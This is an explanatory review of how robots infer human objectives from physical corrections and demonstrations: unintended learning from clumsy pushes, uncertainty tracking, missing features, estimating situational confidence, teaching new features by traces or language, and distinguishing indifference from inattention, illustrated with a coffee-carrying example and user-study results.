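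In the first task, only the table weight was wrong, so the robot carried the cup too high. In the second, the cup weight was wrong too, and the robot also held the cup at the wrong angle. Every participant did both tasks with both rules. Beforehand, the researchers showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one and explained how each rule worked, but didn't tell them to correct one thing at a time.

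| What the researchers measured | Only the table weight wrong | Table and cup weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Distance from table on the final learned path | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
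| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the harder task, one-at-a-time learning also led to less regret, meaning the robot's final learned path lost less reward when judged by the correct objective. But the paths the robot actually followed during the tasks had similar regret overall under the two rules. This is possible because the robot was still learning and the person was still pushing it for part of each movement.

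In the easier task, one-at-a-time learning protected the weight for cup angle, which was already right, but did worse than all-at-once learning on table distance, the only weight that needed to change. The researchers don't settle why, but the clumsy push in the example suggests one explanation. Whenever the cup tipped more than it dropped, the one-at-a-time robot learned nothing about the table, while the all-at-once robot always learned something. In the harder task, the weight for cup angle was also wrong, so updates to it were less likely to be wasted.

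Losey and colleagues expect most real tasks to involve several wrong weights, which would favour one-at-a-time learning. This seems plausible for a new robot in someone's kitchen. It is less obvious for one its owner has corrected many times, because most of the weights may already be right and the owner may want to change only one.

Participants' opinions agreed with the count of wrong-direction updates. They rated the robot that updated one feature at a time as better at updating what they meant to change (p = 0.031) and less likely to learn things they had to undo (p < 0.01), but they didn't feel significantly more successful at teaching it. The robot had only three features to choose from, all easy for a person to see. With a longer list, there would be more wrong features that a slip could change. Nobody in the study had to work out what the features were.

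### Undoing a lesson

Under the update rule, the weights always equal the starting weights plus α times the sum of every feature change so far, so an unintended change stays until the person cancels it with a correction in the opposite direction.

After the first push in the example, the weight on uprightness is 0.85. To bring it back to 1, the person has to make a correction that raises uprightness by 0.3, and this correction can slip too. Suppose every correction also changes the other feature by half as much in the wrong direction. Straightening the cup then lifts it away from the table and undoes part of what the first push taught, so the person has to push down again, which tips the cup a little. The intended changes are 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and so on, adding up to 1.2, twice what the person would have needed with a clean push. If slips were as large as the intended changes, the corrections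 would stay the same size and never end.

The person also has to notice the mistake. A robot that puts slightly less weight on avoiding spills may not tip the cup until it reaches a part of the path where tipping saves some distance. By then the person may have let go. Losey and colleagues plan each new path from the original start instead of from where the person has pushed the arm. If the new path still differs from where the person is holding the arm, the person feels it resist and knows that another correction is needed. But the resistance only reflects the path at that moment, so it doesn't reveal a wrong weight that will matter later.

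One survey question was whether people had to re-teach the robot something it had known well at the start. This must be especially annoying, because their own help made the robot worse. Still, the second study found no significant difference in force or time between the two rules, so we don't have good evidence that correcting these mistakes made the interaction longer. With 12 people and short tasks, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

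### Keeping track of uncertainty

The basic method uses the same α for every weight. A robot that has good reason to keep cups upright therefore learns as much from a slip in uprightness as from a correction to something it knows nothing about. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, replace α with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements. In the simplest case, where each weight affects only its own feature by an equal amount, the learning rate for a weight is

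k = p / (p + n)

where p is the robot's uncertainty about the weight and n is how noisy it expects corrections to be. Suppose n is 0.25, and the robot's uncertainty is 1 for table closeness but only 0.01 for uprightness. The learning rates are then 0.8 and about 0.04. The clumsy push of (0.2, −0.5), which defeated one-at-a-time learning, now gives weights of 0.16 and 0.98. The robot learns something about the table and almost nothing from the slip.

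Losey and O'Malley also use the uncertainty to decide what the robot should do. If a person pushes the arm away from a laptop and happens to push it away from a nearby table too, the robot can be confident about the laptop but unsure about the table. While it is learning, it can start from positions where a correction would show what the person wants it to do near the table. Once nobody is there to correct it, it can plan cautiously and avoid the table.

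The tests of the learning method used only simulated people, across 48 arrangements of the laptop, the table and the starting position. The method learned the correct weights faster and with less regret than a robot with a single learning rate. The paper calls these simulated people biased because they fixed only the worst point on the path, which is a much milder problem than a person always pulling the cup towards themselves.

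A Kalman filter is likely to work poorly when a person makes mistaken corrections. Its uncertainty after a correction can be calculated in advance, so it shrinks by the same amount whether the person pushes well or badly. As with demonstrations, repeating a mistake makes the robot more confident in it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) also point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that the method only weighs the available hypotheses against one another. It therefore can't help when the robot has no feature for what the person is correcting.

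### Reading several pushes together

Adding up the pushes also assumes that each correction makes sense on its own. People often can't fix everything at once, so they temporarily make one thing worse to improve another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries to the wrong place. A person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm towards the right place but stretches or squeezes the bag, and the second push moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation learns that the person doesn't mind crushing the groceries.

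Their method scores the whole sequence of K pushes under each possible set of weights:

D(θ) = Σ δ^(K−k)·R(ξ_k; θ) − γ·Σ‖push_k‖²

Here ξ_k is the path after push k, δ reduces the importance of earlier paths, and γ penalises effort. The method then compares this score with the best score anyone could have achieved with K pushes if θ were correct:

P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ)) / exp(D_best(θ))

This comparison resolves the problem in the grocery example. If the person cares about both the destination and the bag, even the best sequence of one-arm pushes must briefly distort the bag, so the distortion is only weak evidence that they don't care about it.

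Nine people each corrected two Franka Panda arms in five trials, and the robot had to choose which of three sets of weights they were trying to teach. It chose correctly 82% of the time when it considered the whole sequence of corrections, 53% when it considered only the final path, and 31% when it treated the corrections as independent, about the same as guessing. In a simpler task with one simulated robot, the final path worked about as well as the whole sequence because the person could fix nearly everything before the end.

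The same idea could help with the coffee. If someone pushes the cup down and then straightens it, the two movements together suggest they want it low and upright. However, the robot has to find the best possible score for each candidate set of weights in advance, which takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues' experiment had only three candidates, and the researchers had told participants which one to teach.

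### Saying what the push was about

The robot can use what the person says to identify which feature they meant to change, instead of guessing. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to interpret what someone says while correcting the robot. The model identifies the features the person mentions, suggests how much their weights should change, and assigns a confidence to each suggestion. The robot combines these suggestions with the physical correction and sharply reduces the learning rate for any feature the person didn't mention.

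Suppose the person says "keep it lower" while making the first push in the example, and the robot uses a hundredth of the usual α for features they didn't mention. The slip then changes the weight on uprightness from 1 to 0.9985 instead of 0.85. Unlike one-at-a-time learning, this works even when the slip is larger than the intended change, and it lets the person correct two features at once by mentioning both.

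Abi Nader and colleagues report that their method reduced errors in the learned weights by over 70% compared with physical corrections alone and with simpler ways of combining corrections with words. They tested it on robot manipulation and in a driving simulator, where participants corrected a virtual car with a gaming steering wheel. Turning a wheel is much easier than steering a seven-joint arm, so people guiding an arm may make more unintended corrections, which would make their words more useful. But they may also find it harder to explain themselves while concentrating on a physical task, such as moving a cup of coffee without spilling it.

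A robot can combine corrections with several other kinds of feedback, including words. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) combines corrections with demonstrations and stated preferences in one method.

### When people choose to push

All these methods assume that people push the robot for a good reason. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a seven-joint Kinova arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could correct the arm whenever they liked. The researchers programmed it so that either 75% or 25% of its attempts would succeed without correction. Participants thought the arm was learning, but it wasn't.

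People were stricter with the better robot. They corrected it in 9.8% of the attempts that would have succeeded without help, compared with 2.0% for the worse robot. They left 2.8% of the better robot's failures uncorrected, compared with 11.3% for the worse one. The researchers had predicted the opposite on both counts. They suggest that people expect more of a capable robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

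An unnecessary push breaks the assumption that the bent path is better than the planned one, so a robot using the basic method would change its weights even though its plan was fine. A missed correction doesn't directly harm that method, which learns only from pushes, but it can mislead a robot that treats the lack of a push as approval.

In the same experiment, people who used more effort made more precise corrections, but the relationship was weak. A robot that learns twice as much from a push twice as hard therefore treats force as a better sign of precision than it is.

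In later work from the same laboratory, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found that knowing when a person stepped in helped a robot guess early in the correction where the person wanted the gripper to go. The timing added little when the robot was learning the precise limits of an acceptable position.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, go further and drop the assumption that a correction shows what the person ideally wants. They take it to show only that the person prefers the corrected path to the one it replaced. They also assume that the person saw the robot's behaviour getting worse just before the push, either from the start or after an early peak. They tested these assumptions on 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparing the paths after the push was especially useful for inferring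 the person's goal, and the moments before the push were useful for predicting when someone would step in. Using both kinds of evidence worked well for both tasks, even for people whose corrections the robot hadn't learned from.

This is a more believable account of what people mean by a push, but an accidental change can still mislead the robot. If the correction lowers the cup but also tips it, the comparison still ranks a low, tipped cup above a high, upright one. The robot needs other comparisons to learn that the person wanted the cup lower but not tipped. The study also used positions on a flat surface as goals, so the robot didn't have to trade one feature against another.

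Another approach uses corrections to decide where to look for improvements, without copying the corrections. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes a robot that finds the main directions in which people have pushed its joints, tries adjustments in those directions by itself, and keeps the ones that earn more reward on the task. A single clumsy push then has little influence on the final movement, although a slip that people make every time could still become one of the main directions. The robot also needs a way to measure its own success. That is reasonable for a task like inserting a plug, but in the coffee example the reward is what the person was trying to teach.

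## What does the robot learn when the person cares about something it cannot represent?

A correction can change only the weights of features the robot already has. Suppose a robot carrying coffee has a feature for the cup's height above the table but none for its distance from people. Someone pushes the arm away from their body, and the push happens to lower the cup as well. The robot can adjust only the weight for height, so it carries the cup lower from then on. The cup is still too close to the person, who pushes again, and the robot again learns to carry it lower.

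Bobu and colleagues used an example like this in 2018 to show how hypothesis-space misspecification, where the person's objective isn't among those the robot can represent, causes unintended learning. The push may still be accurate. Merker and colleagues study a different problem, where the robot has the right feature but the teacher neglects it. Designers can add more features, but they can't anticipate everything that every user will care about.

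### Why tracking uncertainty doesn't help

Keeping a probability for each objective the robot considers doesn't reveal that all of them are wrong. Suppose the robot considers only two objectives, keeping the cup low and avoiding the laptop, and the person can demonstrate any of 100 paths. The person chooses one that keeps the cup away from their body. With β fixed at a high value, the noisily rational model gives this path a probability of 1 in 1,000 if the person wants the cup low and 1 in 10,000 if they want to avoid the laptop.

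Both objectives predict this path less well than random choice, which would produce it 1 time in 100. But Bayes' rule only compares the two objectives with each other. If they started out equally likely, the robot now assigns a 91% probability to the person wanting the cup low, and a second similar demonstration raises it to 99%.

### Estimating β along with the weights

In 2020, Bobu and colleagues proposed that the robot should estimate β at the same time as the weights instead of leaving the designer to fix it:

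P(θ, β | demonstration) ∝ P(demonstration | θ, β) · P(θ, β)

In the example, suppose β can be either high or close to zero. When it is close to zero, both objectives give the path a probability of about 1 in 100, much higher than either gives it when β is high. About 95% of the total probability therefore goes to the two low-β explanations. The robot's belief that the person wants the cup low is now only 52%, barely changed from where it started.

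Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence. They fix the overall length of the weight vector at 1 so that values of β are comparable. A low β for one objective is evidence against only that objective, but if β is low for every objective, the robot can't explain what the person did.

The right response to low confidence depends on the situation. If the robot is working with someone, it can stop and ask what they meant. If it is doing a task alone and someone briefly interferes, it can ignore the push and carry on. It can also plan with its updated beliefs, which match its earlier ones when all the probability is at β = 0.

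When learning from demonstrations, the robot has time to test many combinations of weights and β. Bobu and colleagues used 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. They approximated the possible movements with 1,500 sample paths, each planned to suit a random set of weights. They acknowledge that they can't justify this sampling method theoretically, though it worked well in practice.

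### Demonstrations the robot could and couldn't explain

To test the method, 12 people guided a seven-joint arm holding a cup of coffee from the upper shelf of a cupboard to just above a table, across a laptop. The robot had three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and clearance from the laptop. Because the researchers told participants what to prioritise, they knew in each case whether the robot had a feature for it.

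When participants had to avoid the laptop, the robot interpreted 10 of the 12 demonstrations correctly and with high confidence. The other two came too close to the laptop. The most likely β fell from about 100 for one good demonstration to about 1 for all 12 combined, because the robot had to estimate a single β for the good and poor demonstrations together. Even so, combining them made the robot more certain of the right weights.

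Participants also had to keep the cup away from their own body, but the robot had no feature for that distance. It placed its probability at the lowest values of β and spread it almost evenly across all the weights. Combining the demonstrations made its lack of confidence even clearer.

The method worked less well when participants did the same thing from a different starting position. Some of their paths happened to keep the cup away from the laptop too, and the robot inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. When others took the shortest path that avoided their body, the robot's confidence stayed low. The problem is feature correlation, meaning that in some demonstrations a feature the robot can represent changes together with one it cannot.

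This mistake may not matter while everything stays in the same place. But if the person moves to the other side of the table, the robot may carry the coffee right past them to avoid the laptop. When the researchers combined all 12, the robot still slightly favoured the laptop explanation, but with less confidence than in a case where it had the right feature.

A feature with the right name may also fail to capture what the person cares about. The robot's table feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path. The best path by this measure therefore lowers the cup immediately and then keeps it just above the table. Most participants lowered it gradually instead, which seems a more natural way to move a cup of coffee.

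Suppose the cup starts 50 cm above the table and the path has 11 evenly spaced points. A steady descent gives heights of 50, 45, 40 and so on down to 0, which add up to 275 cm. If the cup could reach the table by the second point, the total would be 50 cm. By the designers' measure, the steady descent is more than five times as bad.

The robot couldn't clearly tell from a single demonstration what these people wanted, but it found the intended weights after combining all 12. This success is only partial, because a robot that plans with those weights will try to drop the cup to the table as quickly as possible, which most participants didn't do.

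### Measuring how efficient a push is

During a correction, the robot doesn't have time to test every combination of weights and β. Bobu and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that a person first decides what features the new path should have and then uses the smallest push that will produce them. If the push is much larger than necessary, the person was probably trying to change something else.

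Let u be the push, written as a list of turning forces on the joints. The model compares it with every other push ū that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about:

P(u | its effect, β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) / ∫ exp(−βλ‖ū‖²) dū

Here λ sets how much people dislike effort. The weights θ have dropped out because all these pushes would earn the same reward, so the robot can estimate β before it knows what the person wants. If u* is the smallest push with the same effect, approximating the integral around u* gives

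log P ≈ −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2)·log β + constant

where k is the number of turning forces in the push, seven for this arm. The first term favours a low β if the person used more effort than necessary, while the second favours a high one. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the value that balances them:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Suppose a person pushes a seven-joint arm with ‖u‖² = 10, and λ = 1. If the smallest push with the same effect has ‖u*‖² = 9.5, the person wasted little effort and β̂ is 7/(2 × 0.5) = 7. If the smallest push has ‖u*‖² = 2, β̂ is 7/(2 × 8), or about 0.44.

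If the feature responds to force in only one direction, these two pushes are about 13 and 63 degrees from it. The first could be a slightly crooked push towards the table. The second is mostly sideways and lowers the cup only as a side effect.

The estimate also depends on how hard the person pushes. Halving the force of the inefficient push divides both squared values by four, which raises β̂ from 0.44 to 1.75. A gentle push in the wrong direction therefore looks more relevant than a firm one, although it also changes the features less.

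### Learning less from unexplained pushes

The robot uses β̂ to scale down the basic correction update:

θ_new = θ_old + α·w·ΔΦ

The new factor, w, is the probability that the robot's features can explain the push. When w = 1, the robot makes the ordinary update, and when w = 0, it learns nothing from the push.

The researchers converted β̂ into a probability, w, that the robot has the relevant feature. To do this, they recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and measured how often each value of β̂ occurred with and without that feature. Suppose a β̂ of 0.44 is nine times as common when the feature is missing. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, w is about 0.1. With α = 0.5, a push that changes table closeness by 0.6 would then raise the weight on table closeness by 0.03 instead of 0.3. The full calculation of w also depends on how much the features changed.

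People often change several features by accident, so the robot calculates a separate β̂ for each one. The method also has a setting for the expected variation in features when a push has nothing to do with them. If this setting is much too high or much too low, w goes back to 1 and the robot learns from everything again. Bobu and colleagues had no automatic way to choose the setting.

The pushes came from another 12 people, who each corrected the cup's height, its angle or its distance from their body while the robot followed a fixed path. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been with different sets of features available to the robot. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017) and close to zero when it didn't. Pushes aimed at a missing feature still noticeably changed the features the robot had, so a robot using the ordinary update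 would have learned something wrong.

However, β̂ varied widely even when the robot had the right feature. If someone corrects a known feature clumsily, the robot may therefore assign the push a low β̂ and learn too little from it.

### Does this help people correct a robot?

Bobu and colleagues then ran a study in which 12 people corrected a robot while it was learning. None of them had used this robot before, but ten had technical backgrounds. The robot took a cup from the participant and put it on the table, either carrying it too high or holding it at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot had no feature for what the participant had to correct. Every participant used both the ordinary update and the one that estimates β.

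| What the researchers measured | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference | Lower when estimating β (p = 0.001) |
| Total change in the weights during learning | No significant difference | Smaller when estimating β (p = 0.0025) |

Regret here is the difference in feature values between the path the robot took and the desired path. The total change in the weights shows how much the robot's objective swung back and forth. In one example, a robot using the ordinary update moved up and down while a person tried to straighten the cup, because the robot kept changing the weight for height.

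In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate it significantly better at understanding the task or completing it the way they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction to the cup's angle still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

The results probably show the method at its best, because the researchers had calibrated it using corrections to the same features on the same kind of arm, and had shown participants the right path beforehand. A robot in someone's home would have to recognise corrections to features that nobody had thought of during calibration.

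### What low confidence can't reveal

A low β can mean that a feature is missing, or that the person is behaving in a way the noisily rational model doesn't predict. Someone who takes a strange path because the arm is too heavy for them can produce the same low β as someone protecting an object the robot doesn't know about. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish these cases. If the robot responds by asking to learn a new feature, it will waste the time of the person struggling with the arm's weight.

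A high β can also be misleading, especially if the robot can represent a very wide range of objectives. A neural network that calculates reward directly from the positions of the joints and objects can assign high reward to almost any single path, including its wobbles. The robot will then seem to understand the person perfectly. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem, and expect that the robot would need enough varied demonstrations that no single wrong objective could explain them all. A richer hypothesis space is therefore less likely to leave out what the person cares about, but it also makes any omission harder to detect.

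### Teaching the missing feature

Ignoring a correction protects what the robot has already learned, but the person still doesn't get what they wanted. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) proposes that the robot ask the person to teach it the missing feature through a new kind of guidance called a feature trace. The person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot about the laptop, they start with the cup directly above the laptop and guide the arm away until they are comfortable with the distance.

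The robot assumes only that the feature's value falls steadily along the trace, so the person never has to give the feature a number. Every earlier position should score higher than every later one. A trace with 31 recorded positions therefore gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 comparisons, and ten such traces give 4,650.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, describe how a small neural network φ learns from these comparisons. For an earlier position s and a later one s′, the probability that s has the higher value is

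P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the recorded order. It also pushes all the traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. If a trace starts or stops partway between those values, the person can give a percentage instead.

The robot asks for traces when β̂ falls below a threshold. After learning the new feature, the robot adds it to its list with a weight of zero, then returns to the original push to work out the weight. Traces also cover places that good demonstrations avoid. Nobody who cares about the laptop would demonstrate carrying coffee over it, but a trace starts there.

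An expert who knew how the algorithm worked taught six features to a real seven-joint robot arm. Four traces were enough for the robot to learn the table and laptop features well, but it needed more to learn a feature that discouraged passing over or between two objects. The researchers also had to train the network on either positions or orientations, because it picked up accidental correlations between them when it received both.

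The evidence for non-experts is weaker. The 12 participants all had technical backgrounds, and because of the pandemic they taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. They gave ten traces for each of three features: height above the table, distance from the laptop and distance from a person. The features they taught were much closer in quality to expert features than to random ones. The difference from expert features wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with so few people this doesn't show that they taught as well as experts. Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but struggled to make them with a mouse.

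The researchers then tested whether these features were good enough for learning rewards by comparing them with a neural network that learned the reward directly from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When the robot was missing only one feature, adding a novice-taught version gave a significantly more accurate reward than the network did. When novices taught all the features, there was no reliable advantage. In both tests, an expert supplied the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights, so the results don't show how well a novice could teach both the features and the weights.

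The researchers also told participants which feature to teach. At home, someone may feel that the robot is moving badly without being able to say which feature is wrong. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of something a person might care about but not know how to trace.

### Naming features in words

Saying "keep away from my laptop" takes less work than guiding the arm away from it ten times. A language model can also suggest a missing feature without the person saying anything. Peng, Li and colleagues (*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, 2024) gave a language model the person's demonstration and the path the robot would have taken. The model suggested a feature to explain the difference and wrote code to calculate it. The robot then used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find the feature's weight, and repeated the process if its path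 still didn't match the demonstration.

The experiment used a simulated arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. The table shows the robot's scores after the objects had moved, from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best possible one. In the second column, the language model chose both the features and the weights without seeing a demonstration.

| Missing feature | Model compares paths | Model sees no demonstration | Random path |
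|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop clearance | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Cup angle | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Distance from the person | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

The comparison helped a lot with the laptop but not at all with distance from the person. These scores come from GPT-4o, so a current model might do better. The researchers also used the true features to decide when the robot had learned enough, which wouldn't be possible with a real user. Peng and colleagues suggest the person could judge the robot's behaviour instead.

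Language can also help when the robot has too much information instead of too little. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) gave a robot 19 numbers describing its hand, the objects and the person. A language model used the person's instruction to mark which numbers mattered. During training, the researchers randomly changed the others and penalised the reward model if its score changed too. Unlike deleting those numbers, this lets the robot still use one that the language model wrongly marked as irrelevant.

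If someone says only "stay away", the language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path to work out what they want the robot to avoid. When the demonstrated path avoids several things, the model lists all the possible meanings. This keeps open the possibilities that the person cares about the laptop or their own body, but doesn't settle which is right. According to Hwang and colleagues, their method did up to 15% better than earlier ways of combining language with inverse reinforcement learning, and used up to 4.7 times less data.

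A robot may also represent a feature but not when that feature matters. A cup's angle matters much more when the cup is full than when it is empty. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) adds a learned function that adjusts each feature's value to the situation before the robot applies its weight. One weight can then represent how much the person cares about spills, while the function determines when the cup's angle makes a spill likely.

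If a robot adds a new feature after every complaint, its list fills up with features that no longer matter. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that can also broaden and remove features. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds distance from the laptop, extends it to other electronics and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. In a simple navigation task that needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.78 when a language model rewrote the whole list in one step.

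Twelve people, five with little or no robot experience, typed corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the method of Peng and colleagues for understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences. As in the earlier studies, the researchers decided what participants should want, and they chose sensible preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

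FLEX uses corrections to decide which features matter, but not how much they matter. If someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", it does not give that feature more weight. It also relies on the language model's common sense, which can fail when a person's preferences are unusual. If someone wants their coffee next to the laptop so they can reach it while working, the robot may learn to keep the coffee away from all their electronics.

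## Can the robot tell indifference from inattention?

Suppose a person gives four demonstrations of the coffee task. The cup stays upright in all of them, but it passes 12, 35, 20 and 48 cm from the laptop. The person may not mind how close the cup gets, or they may mind a lot but have been too busy keeping it upright to control the distance. The robot has a feature for laptop clearance, but it can't tell why the distance varied.

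Merker and colleagues call a feature underspecified when it matters to the teacher but the demonstrations say little about it. With a separate β for each feature, their model of the teacher is

P(movement) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁ + β₂θ₂Φ₂ + …)

For each feature, β (how reliably the teacher attends to it) and θ (how much they care about it) affect the probability of a demonstration only through their product. The model therefore predicts the same demonstrations from a teacher who reliably attends to the laptop but is nearly indifferent to it (β = 1, θ = 0.2) as from one who cares a lot about it but pays it little attention (β = 0.2, θ = 1), since both products are 0.2.

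This ambiguity does little harm when a single β covers the whole reward, because changing β rescales all the weights together and leaves the best path unchanged. But separate βs let the weights change relative to one another, which can change the best path. Suppose uprightness has a weight of 1, and going around the laptop raises clearance by 0.5 but lowers uprightness by 0.2. If clearance has a weight of 0.2, the detour changes the reward by 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.1, and the robot goes over the laptop. If clearance has a weight of 1, the detour raises the reward by 0.3, and the robot goes around.

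Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a "planner", the process that turns that reward into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Even a robot that could predict a person perfectly in every situation therefore couldn't work out what they want without assuming something about how they plan.

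Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that every sensible explanation has a rival of similar simplicity with the reward reversed, though this argument is somewhat less formal because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. For example, someone who always keeps the cup upright could be trying to spill it and failing every time. The noisily rational model avoids this conclusion only by assuming that people's β is never negative, which the robot didn't learn from them. To separate indifference from inattention, the robot also needs information beyond the recorded movements, and the most obvious source is the person.

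### Looking for neglected features

The method that Merker and colleagues published in May 2026 first works out what to ask about. It relies on the idea that people who attend to a feature keep it fairly steady from one demonstration to the next. For each feature, the robot calculates the variance across the n demonstrations:

σ² = Σ(value − average)² / (n − 1)

The four laptop distances average 28.75 cm and have a variance of about 256 cm², which corresponds to a typical deviation of 16 cm.

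Whether that is a lot depends on the task, so the researchers build reference distributions from simulated teachers. These teachers attend to some features and ignore the others, in every possible combination. With four features, there are 16 combinations. For each one, the simulation generates 20 demonstrations, repeatedly draws ten of them and records how much each feature varies. The robot can then compare the variance it observes with what is normal when teachers attend to that feature and when they ignore it:

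P(neglected features | variances) ∝ P(neglected features) × Π P(variance of feature i | attended or ignored)

The symbol Π means the robot multiplies the terms for all the features. Suppose a variance of 256 cm² is eight times as likely when teachers neglect the laptop as when they attend to it. If the robot considered both equally likely beforehand, it now calculates an 89% probability that they neglected the laptop. It calculates a probability for every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set.

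This step can't separate indifference from inattention, because both make a feature vary. It can also miss errors caused by a teacher's physical limits. Someone who can't reach far may guide the robot past the laptop at 15 cm every time. The low variance makes that distance look deliberate, so nothing prompts the robot to ask about it.

Variation can also be deliberate. When the instruction doesn't explain a difference between demonstrations, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, treat it as a sign of a hidden preference. Perhaps the laptop was closed when the cup passed at 12 and 20 cm, and open when it passed at 35 and 48 cm. The person would then have been paying close attention, but fitting a single variance to all four demonstrations would make that person look careless.

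Merker and colleagues also treat attention as all or nothing, and survey research suggests this can exaggerate how much people ignore. In these surveys, people choose between options that differ in cost and other attributes. A common statistical model divides respondents into those who ignored an attribute and those who gave it one fixed weight, and one study using it implied that 90% of respondents ignored cost. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, reanalysed three survey datasets with models that also allowed for weak preferences. The estimated share of people ignoring an attribute fell substantially, sometimes to zero.

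The reference distributions also leave out intermediate cases, because their simulated teachers either attend to a feature or ignore it completely. The robot will therefore probably mistake a person who cares slightly about the laptop for someone who neglected it. At this stage, the mistake only leads the robot to ask an unnecessary question.

Eye tracking might provide another clue. If someone kept looking at the laptop but still passed it at very different distances, they are less likely to have forgotten about it. If they never looked at it, they could have been indifferent or too busy, so the robot would learn little. Saran and colleagues used gaze for an easier problem, working out which object a movement referred to.

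### Asking for new demonstrations

Once the robot has picked out the laptop, it says that it is uncertain how to handle its distance from the laptop and asks for more demonstrations that focus on that distance. It then learns from the old and new demonstrations together, but with different assumptions about what the teacher was attending to in each set.

| Demonstrations | β for uprightness | β for laptop clearance |
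|---|---|---|
| Original | High | Low |
| New | Low | High |

The robot looks for a single set of weights that explains both groups. Because it now assumes a high β for the laptop in the new demonstrations, it can infer the laptop's weight from the product of the two. The weight must be high if the person consistently keeps the cup well away from the laptop, and low if the distance still varies widely.

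This works only if the request changes people's attention in the way the robot assumes. But someone who doesn't care about the laptop may guide the robot well away from it just because the robot mentioned it, and the robot would then learn a preference the person doesn't have.

The researchers first tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm with four features: laptop clearance, height above the table, distance from a person and uprightness. Simulated teachers gave ten demonstrations while neglecting one or two features, then up to five more in response to the robot's requests. The robot recovered the true reward faster than when it asked about features at random, and did nearly as well as a version that was told which features the teachers had neglected. The size of the advantage depended on which features were neglected. Neglecting height above the table had little effect, because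 teachers who attended to the other three often still gave good demonstrations.

These conditions are favourable because the simulated teachers behaved as the robot assumed. They attended to each feature either reliably or not at all, like the teachers used to build the reference distributions.

### Twelve people and a real arm

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a Franka arm carrying a mug. The participants had moderate experience with robots, averaging 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot asked each participant for new demonstrations in three ways: without guidance, after showing the path it currently ranked highest, or after an explanation that named the neglected feature. That feature was distance from a person in one task and distance from the laptop in the other.

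The researchers added each participant's demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how the learned reward changed. They scored each learned reward by the true reward of the paths it ranked highest, from 0 for the worst available path to 1 for the best.

| How the robot asked | Change in reward | Workload out of 100 | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
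| After showing its path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| After naming the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature led to significantly better rewards than either alternative (p < 0.001), although the improvement was only about 2% of the scale. Workload and preference did not differ significantly. Some people who preferred to see the robot's path said it gave them something concrete to fix, but participants often misidentified the problem after watching it.

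The improvement depended on both the weighting and the explanation. The results in the table use the special βs only when the robot named the feature. When the researchers treated all the features alike for the same demonstrations, the reward fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When they applied the special βs in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183), though naming the feature still gave slightly better results.

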